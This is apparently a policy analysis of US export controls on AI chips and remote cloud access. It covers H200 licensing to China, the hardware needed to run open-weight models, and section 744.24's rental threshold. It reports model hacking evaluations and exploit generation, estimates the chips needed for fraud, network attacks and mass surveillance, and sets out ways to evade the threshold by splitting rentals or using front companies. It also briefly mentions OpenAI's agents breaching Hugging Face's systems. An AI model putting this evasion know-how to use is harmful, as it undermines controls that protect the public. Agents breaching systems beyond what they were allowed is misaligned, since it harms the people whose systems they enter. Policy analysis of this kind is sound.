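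To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so BIS evidently set the limits just above that chip's specifications. Nine months earlier, the government had treated the H20's 4,000 gigabytes a second as a reason to require a license.

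*BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, sets out what an exporter must certify. The table groups the main conditions by subject.

| Concern | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | Performance is below both limits, and the model was already on sale in the United States | A test of each shipment by an independent laboratory in the United States |
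| Supply | China and Macau receive no more than half as much of the product as US customers, whose orders are not delayed | The exporter's sales and production records |
| The buyer | No party is on a prohibited list, the buyer screens its own customers, and the site has physical security | The exporter's inquiries and the buyer's procedures |
| The use | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no access for prohibited users, including remote access | The exporter's certification and the buyer's conduct after delivery |

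The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial ties to the exporter or the user. But it finishes its work before the chip leaves the country, and a performance test cannot show what the chip will later run. The conditions on use must be met for as long as someone operates the chip, and meeting them depends mostly on the buyer.

Inference appears in the conditions for data centers that rent out computing power. The exporter must describe how the data center will limit its services, "including AI model training and inference", to prevent unauthorized access. The exporter must also identify any intended remote users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule doesn't require the data center to examine what an authorized customer asks a model to do.

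The more lenient policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a shipment from a third country to China, or a sale in Singapore to a company with a Chinese parent. In November 2026, it added a rule on chips in foreign data centers that such companies use remotely.

### The arguments over selling H200s

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release, arguing that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of such sales also hope that Chinese firms will remain dependent on American chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, some argue that strict controls encourage China to develop its own chips, while opponents of the sales reply that they fill gaps Chinese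 chipmakers cannot yet fill.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the 50 percent cap would allow about 890,000 H200s and MI325Xs to go to China, based on the slightly under two million that American customers bought in the previous year. If all 890,000 arrived, China's total processing power would be more than three and a half times its projected level for 2026. IAPS expects an even larger gain for inference because of the chips' memory.

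IAPS also estimates that DeepSeek could serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. The same chips could instead run two million agents at once, if each chip can serve 20 agents, as in the rough calculation for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. The rule has no separate limit for that use.

IAPS mainly objects that nobody can feasibly control the end uses. Once chips are in China, an American exporter can't confirm that they have stayed where they should be or that a cloud company is checking its customers. Even if the exporter could do both, IAPS considers it infeasible to monitor what the chips are doing. It adds that the Chinese army has issued dozens of tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, which makes it hard to separate commercial buyers from military ones.

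The tenders are good evidence that the army wants such tools but weaker evidence that it needs H200s. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the army can run them on other chips. A commercial buyer's H200s could still help the army indirectly by giving DeepSeek more capacity to develop better models. A ban on military use of the chips would not necessarily prevent that.

License conditions may also deter some misuse without constant monitoring. A large Chinese company that wants to keep buying American chips has a reason to turn away prohibited customers, since BIS could refuse its next license application. That incentive depends on a reasonable chance that BIS will discover violations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agency has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

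### What BIS approved and what arrived

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026.

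EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent could each receive 150,000 chips, half from each manufacturer. Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou could receive 75,000 each. The repeated figure suggests that each manufacturer could sell at most 75,000 chips to one customer. Baidu could receive 43,000 and the carmaker BYD could receive 4,000.

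Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the approval of about one chip in four as a sign that officials weren't approving everything. But IAPS had calculated that the volume cap would allow 890,000 chips, and the number approved was about 99 percent of that. If that estimate is right, the cap alone would have forced BIS to turn down most of the requested chips, so the low approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully it checked the buyers.

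Other evidence raises doubts about those checks. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the committee reported that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast called fake. The New York Times found that they had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast did not know whether BIS had approved sales to them. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

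BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions, and Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which received about 31 percent of the approved allowance, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. But BIS had approved some buyers' licenses before the Pentagon listed them. The Pentagon's list is also separate from the Entity List and the Military End-User List, which BIS uses to restrict exports, so being on the Pentagon's list did not automatically disqualify a buyer.

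Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than BIS approved. The released records, dated May 11, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

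Beijing was also restricting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that China was admitting the chips case by case and that buyers had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. That requirement was hard to reconcile with US policy, which favors only direct exports to users in China and Macau. Beijing's restrictions also weaken the argument that sales will keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing can limit that dependence by refusing imports.

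Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the average price was $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the total BIS approved for both manufacturers. If IAPS's estimate scales in proportion, 80,000 chips would add a little over 20 percent to China's projected processing power. These figures do not include AMD's deliveries. On November 17, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

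By the earlier rough estimate, even the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance or Tencent had received by August might be enough for a project like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, if the company also had a model as good as OpenAI's.

### Can a threshold single out inference?

A regulator can limit a chip's training performance while leaving it good at inference, as the H20 shows. Limiting inference while preserving training is much harder, because training includes the same calculations as inference, plus further calculations to adjust the weights. A chip with enough arithmetic and memory to train a large model can therefore also run one. Limiting memory bandwidth would slow inference, but it would also slow the parts of training that depend on memory.

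A regulator could not reliably separate inference chips from training chips by their ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. The H20 can perform 37 operations for each byte it reads, compared with 295 for the H100, but the H200, which companies use for both training and inference, has a ratio of 206. A buyer can also connect many inference chips to train a model, especially if their links are as fast as the H20's.

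Changes in training further weaken the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and developers adjust its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. A company could use chips sold for inference to generate the attempts and a smaller number of other chips to update the weights.

Thresholds for individual chips also do little to limit the total capacity a buyer can assemble. If BIS halved the memory bandwidth permitted per chip, a buyer could get the same overall bandwidth from twice as many chips, at a higher cost in equipment and electricity. The 50 percent cap in the January 2026 rule does set an overall limit, but it covers the whole Chinese market and rises with American sales. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have come closer to limiting what a single operator could deploy,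 because it counted computing power by company.

No measure of a chip's performance can separate dangerous inference from ordinary inference, because the difference lies in the user's purpose and in what happens to the answer. A model uses the same kind of arithmetic to look for a flaw in a program whether its user intends to repair the flaw or exploit it. The January 2026 rule therefore has to rely on its conditions about buyers and uses, which target armies, intelligence agencies, weapons programs and listed companies. A licensed data center in Shanghai could rent its H200s to a customer who is on no prohibited list and who uses them to run agents that extort money from hospitals. The customer would be committing a crime, but the data center may have met every condition that Morgan Lewis describes.

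## What can be run on hardware that no rule controls?

Anyone with a model's weights and a machine that can hold them can run the model privately, without a data center or an export license. Developers publish the weights of many models, and people in most countries can buy a powerful gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. China is an exception because the card's total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700 exceeds the export limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed a version for China with slower arithmetic but at first left the memory and bandwidth unchanged, so that version could run a model for one user about as fast as the original.

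### Fitting a model into memory

A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The memory they need is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can quantize a model by rounding its parameters to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 40 billion parameters then needs 40 × 4 ÷ 8 = 20 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes.

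Running a model takes memory for its key-value cache and supporting software as well as its weights. For a 40-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, Epoch AI allows 21.6 gigabytes for the weights, at slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, about 7 gigabytes for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 gigabytes for the software. The total is about 31 gigabytes, so 40 billion parameters is roughly the most the card can hold. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 16 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters.

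The best open-weight models are far larger. Amazon Ergo was the leading American one in December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026). Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the weights alone at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Weights (gigabytes) | RTX 5090 cards | H200 chips |
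|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion parameters | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 | 16 | 4 |
| Amazon Ergo | 550 | 18 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 | 44 | 10 |

An owner would need some extra memory for caches. Since H200s usually come in servers of eight, Ergo would fit on one server and Kimi K3 on two. Five linked desktop computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each could also hold Ergo but would run it much more slowly.

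### Speed and number of copies

The RTX 5090's memory bandwidth is about 1.8 terabytes a second. If the card has to read 21.6 gigabytes of weights for each token, it can generate at most about 83 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, it would take about a week to generate 50 million tokens, the largest budget AISI allowed on its shorter hacking tasks, and a patient attacker could tolerate that wait.

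Most large models, including the mixture-of-experts models Ergo and Kimi K3, use only some of their parameters for each token. They would be hopelessly slow on small machines if they used them all. Ergo uses 55 billion per token, which take up 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An ordinary desktop computer's main memory is much slower than a graphics card's and can be read at roughly 100 gigabytes a second. A desktop with enough memory to hold Ergo could therefore produce at most three or four tokens a second, and would need more than five months to produce 50 million. Epoch AI notes that people can run larger models on one card by keeping some weights in main memory or by rounding the weights more severely, but this usually makes the models much slower or worse.

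Running many copies is harder still, because each needs its own cache. An RTX 5090 holding a 40-billion-parameter model has room for only one 8,000-token conversation. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 10,000 agents working at once would need 10,000 cards, costing $25 million at the 2025 price. Newer models with more compact caches would need fewer cards. Even so, someone with one card can run a moderately capable assistant but not a large number of them.

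### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming card performed about as well as the best models overall had 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 6.3 months on an index of several tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. It was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

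The lag is shorter when open-weight models of all sizes are included. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 the average lag was three months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

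Raschka's comparison of December 3, 2026, measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By this method, the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

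These numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o's release. By the combined score of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Llama had only caught up with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of about seven months.

### Do public tests understate the gap?

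When a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in a single model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with three leading American models. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and the American models scored between 91 and 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the others scored between 61 and 80. Z.ai had placed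 its model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. GPQA Diamond can no longer separate strong models because their scores are too close to 100 percent, and PortBench requires longer work than a multiple-choice exam. Closed models may be further ahead on long tasks. For dangerous uses such as hacking, which often take many steps, either explanation suggests that the lag is longer than three or four months. CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's overall lag at about six months.

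### What open-weight models can do for an attacker

Hacking tests provide the most direct evidence of danger. In July 2026, AISI estimated, mainly from GLM-5.2, that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Three months after the July estimate, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

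UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company's network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the remaining gap less to weaker knowledge of cybersecurity than to lower reliability over long operations.

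Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. For the public release, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. In an experiment reported in October, it compared this version with one trained on everything. Each model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control of the program (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers.

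| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, only a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the hacking skill evidently comes with general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. DeepSeek's model, which is also open, scored higher than the released version, so the removal did little to reduce what an attacker could download. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing a model that went beyond the most capable hacking systems already available.

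Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to produce working exploits for six unpatched releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. The attacker has to act before users receive the update, but at that price a small criminal group could afford to do it repeatedly.

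A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses those options. Users can also remove the refusals trained into a model, though they often don't have to. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious questions about hacking in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to develop an exploit in ten practical tasks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but not of a working route to a biological weapon.

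Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. The objection is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

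Some governments and developers have begun to restrict the models themselves. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If China treated publishing weights as an export, such a rule could affect attackers whatever hardware they used, but it could not recall copies people have already downloaded.

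### Chips made in China

A state that needs more than a few servers can make its own accelerators. In China, Huawei is the leading supplier, and Cambricon and other companies also design AI chips. By widely reported estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, and has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. Its arithmetic speed is about four-fifths of the H200's, and its bandwidth is about two-thirds. With the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier examples, it could produce 32 tokens a second for one user, compared with the H200's 48.

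Huawei's road map, published in September 2025, included separate chips for the two phases of inference. The Ascend 950PR, due in early 2026, was meant for prefill and had a planned bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, was meant for decode and training, with a planned 4 terabytes a second. This division lets Huawei save its fastest memory, which US rules make hard for China to import, for the work that needs it most.

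Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make vary widely. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips alone in 2026. That many would have the same total memory bandwidth as 400,000 H200s. The IAPS estimate of the effect of H200 sales implies that, without those sales, China's projected processing power for 2026 was equal to that of roughly 350,000 H200s. If each H200 could serve 20 agents, China could run about seven million agents at once.

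US rules indirectly limit the supply of Chinese-made chips through controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. BIS's warning against using Ascend chips may also deter companies that do business in the United States. But BIS cannot refuse a license for a chip that Huawei makes in China and sells to the Chinese army, so end-use conditions on American exports don't apply to that chip.

### Which dangers need thousands of chips?

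The table gives rough estimates for five harmful uses, based on the speeds worked out above. The workloads are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

| Use | Assumed work | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on making a weapon | A few conversations a day | One gaming card, or one or two servers for the best open models |
| Personalized fraud | 7,000 emails a day, 1,000 tokens each | One gaming card |
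| An attack on one poorly defended network | 100 million tokens | One or two eight-chip servers |
| Reading the messages of 100 million people | 10,000 tokens per person per day | 1,000 to 3,000 H200s |
| Running 100,000 agents at once | 20 agents per chip | 5,000 H200s |

Fraud needs little hardware because each message is short and the sender doesn't need to write them all at once. A single gaming card producing 83 tokens a second generates about seven million a day. For weapons advice, the limits are the model's knowledge and the user's laboratory skills, and more chips would add little to either.

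For the network attack, an eight-chip server running Ergo could generate 100 million tokens in about a week, even if it ran no faster than a single H200's bandwidth allows. Kimi K3 needs two servers and succeeded once in ten attempts, so an attacker might have to try repeatedly. At $30,000 a chip, two such servers would cost about $480,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford but most individuals could not. Using a hosted model is far cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the developer's advertised price.

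Mass surveillance is different because it involves so much text. Reading a trillion tokens a day with a 40-billion-parameter model would take about 940 H200s at full speed, and more in practice because real systems run well below that. A model a tenth of the size would need a tenth as many chips, so a government willing to accept cruder analysis could manage with a few hundred.

Hardware controls are therefore most useful against surveillance of whole populations and very large teams of agents, though both will need fewer chips as inference costs keep falling. States are the actors most likely to want these capabilities, and China has its own supply of chips. Matching the bandwidth of 5,000 H200s would take about 7,500 Ascend 910Cs, just over 1 percent of the number Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. A criminal group has no such supplier, but it would need thousands of chips only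 for the duration of an operation and could try to rent them.

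## Can the rules reach people who rent chips or use a hosted model?

People can run AI without owning any chips. Some rent chips from a cloud company and use them over the internet to run whatever model they like. Others use a hosted model, sending requests to a company that runs it and getting answers back. A cloud company knows who pays for its chips and how many they use, but it generally doesn't read the output of a customer's model. A company that hosts a model receives every request in full and can refuse it.

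People who can't afford to buy powerful machines may still be able to rent them. The two eight-chip servers needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $480,000 to buy. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour when it estimated its own running costs in 2025. At that price, renting sixteen chips for a week would cost about $5,400.

### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS understood an export as shipping hardware or sending software code abroad, or making code available for download there. A customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Singapore receives only the results of calculations, and the server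 stays in Singapore.

BIS took the same view of hosted software. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its server if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

The opinion left a gap as chip controls tightened. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in most other countries, and it confirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy H100s but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data center without one, unless another rule applied, such as the one on military uses. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the security think tank IST, calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

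### Early proposals to check cloud customers

Banks have to establish who their customers are, a duty known as know-your-customer. US officials proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. In October 2023, BIS asked for public comments on cloud rentals to customers from embargoed countries who were developing large AI models. Later that month, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to draft reporting rules for cloud companies.

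The department published its proposal in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and the foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks had a separate legal basis, an order from Trump's first term, but a year later IST still described such checks as something new legislation would bring.

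For small-scale misuse, the 2024 proposal was stricter than the rule BIS adopted, because its identity checks applied to rentals of any size. A foreign criminal renting eight chips would have had to show real or forged identification. But the reporting duty covered only training, so the cloud company would not have had to report a customer who rented chips to run a hacking agent.

BIS also tried to influence data centers through their need for chips. In October 2024, it created a program that let approved foreign data centers get American chips faster. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants might have to provide detailed information about their customers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, added a know-your-customer warning sign for companies that rent out computing power. JD Supra reported that one of the rule's exceptions required some buyers to promise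 not to pass chips on to countries outside a trusted group, even by renting out access. The government never enforced the rule.

In January 2026, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would clarify that export control law covers some foreign use of computing power located in the United States. IST expected that cloud companies would need to check their customers more strictly under the act.

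### The November 2026 rule

BIS put its own rule into force on November 19, 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used its powers under a 2018 export control law to act without first asking for public comment. The rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) says the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

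The new section of the regulations, 744.24, requires a license for supplying chips to a data center that will sell certain customers a large amount of access. The legal trigger is still a chip that crosses a border, or that changes hands or uses inside a foreign country. The section does not make logging in to a server an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's findings, describes the rule as treating remote access as one.

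The section covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and companies whose ultimate parent is in one of them. The law firm Perkins Coie listed 22 such countries in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as a Chinese customer wherever it rents. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore may not, if no parent company remains in China.

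The exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge", in the broad legal sense described earlier, that the chips will serve such customers above the threshold. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. It reviews applications case by case, so it may grant a license.

The threshold for computing power is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP scores of the chips providing the access. A data center cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among buildings that work as one system. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

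Section 744.24 can also apply when the use of chips changes after the original shipment. If a data center in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must get a license, even if it was not a party to the original sale. The rule also removes an exemption that other parts of the regulations give to foreign products with only a small share of American content, so it covers a server assembled in Taiwan with Nvidia chips.

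Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which would make it hard to replace or add chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports that as recently as May 2026, BIS told bona fide data center operators they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

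Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows each user, don't need a license because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption depends more directly on what the chips are doing than any other part of the section. A Chinese video company could rent 10,000 accelerators abroad to recommend videos by day and use them for other work at night. To detect this, the data center or BIS would need a way to tell the two workloads apart.

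A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

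The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, so "advanced SI models" means advanced AI models. BIS's opening summary mentions only training as a concern, but its fuller explanation refers to "training or running" such models. The dangers it lists include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Someone who already has a capable model could attempt any of these through inference alone.

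### How much inference fits under the threshold?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. An older BIS figure, reported by Perkins Coie, supports this conversion. It equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip.

The limit allows different amounts of inference depending on the chip. The table includes Nvidia's newer B200, based on the company's published specifications.

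| Chip | TPP | Most chips under the threshold | Their total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,536 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3,634 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,664 |

A customer who rents H200s instead of H100s gets 43 percent more bandwidth without using more of the allowance. The H20 may not count toward it, because the section covers chips in entry 3A090 of the control list and the H20 falls just below that entry's limits. A foreign data center could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers under this section.

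To turn chips into tokens, it helps to use figures from a real service. DeepSeek published a day's results for its V3 and R1 models in early 2025. It used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. In 24 hours, they processed 608 billion tokens of input, more than half of it from stored caches, and wrote 168 billion tokens of output. In proportion, 757 chips could write:

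168 billion × 757 ÷ 1,814 ≈ 70 billion tokens a day

The chips could write about 70 billion tokens a day, or about 811,000 a second, and would also process about 254 billion tokens of input. DeepSeek's users each received 20 to 22 tokens a second. At 21 tokens a second, the chips could write about 39,000 answers at the same time.

The chips would probably support fewer dangerous agents than that. DeepSeek's models used 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with 55 billion for Amazon Ergo. Each conversation stored about 5,000 tokens of text on average, while an agent on a long hacking task may accumulate many times more. At the 20 agents per chip assumed in earlier examples, 757 chips would support about 15,000 agents.

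Even 15,000 agents is more than the 10,000 that OpenAI had working on the Navier–Stokes problem. In less than two days, 757 chips running at DeepSeek's rate could generate as many tokens as that whole project did. The customer would need a model as good as OpenAI's, and a larger model would take longer, but the threshold itself would not stop such a project.

The same number of chips is much less useful for training. Running at 40 percent of their peak arithmetic speed, a typical rate for training, 757 H100s would need about 386 days to perform the 10^25 operations in the European Union's threshold for advanced models. The rule therefore hinders training a leading model far more than running one.

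### What the rule leaves open

The threshold would hardly affect a criminal group, because running Kimi K3 takes sixteen chips, about 2 percent of the threshold. The section also doesn't cover a group based outside the embargoed countries, however much it rents. A cloud company may still turn such a customer away, and the police can demand the company's records, but neither depends on export rules.

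A state or a large company has to work harder. If it wanted 100,000 agents, it would need about 5,000 H200s. It could rent 757 chips from each of seven unrelated data centers, provided that none of them had other Chinese customers who pushed it over the threshold. Training one model across the seven sites would require fast links between them, but agents could work separately and exchange short text messages over the ordinary internet. The definition of linked data centers seems to concern facilities that are run as one system, so the data centers of seven competing companies would probably not qualify just because they shared a customer.

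At larger scales, splitting the work becomes impractical. A million agents would need about 50,000 chips spread across 67 unrelated data centers, and every data center would have to accept the customer without noticing what the customer was doing. A company that serves a popular chatbot would struggle to hide this. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. That suggests the rule is already affecting large rentals, though most of that business may have been harmless.

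SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. This would make sense under the threshold, because they could split inference across many small rentals and keep their largest clusters for training.

The rules also leave a gap for data centers inside the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips and keeps them in Virginia, no chip leaves the country, so section 744.24 apparently does not stop the company from renting them to a Chinese customer. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to cover such cases. A Chinese intelligence agency running secret operations in Virginia would risk American investigators seizing the servers, but a commercial laboratory with nothing to hide might accept that risk.

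A state can also rent through a front company whose headquarters and owners appear to be elsewhere. The rule then works only if the data center discovers the real owner.

### Arguments over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the rule as a logical extension of the controls on physical shipments. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits. This argument is strong if the limits themselves make sense, because a license requirement on buying 10,000 chips has little effect on a company that can rent the same number in another country.

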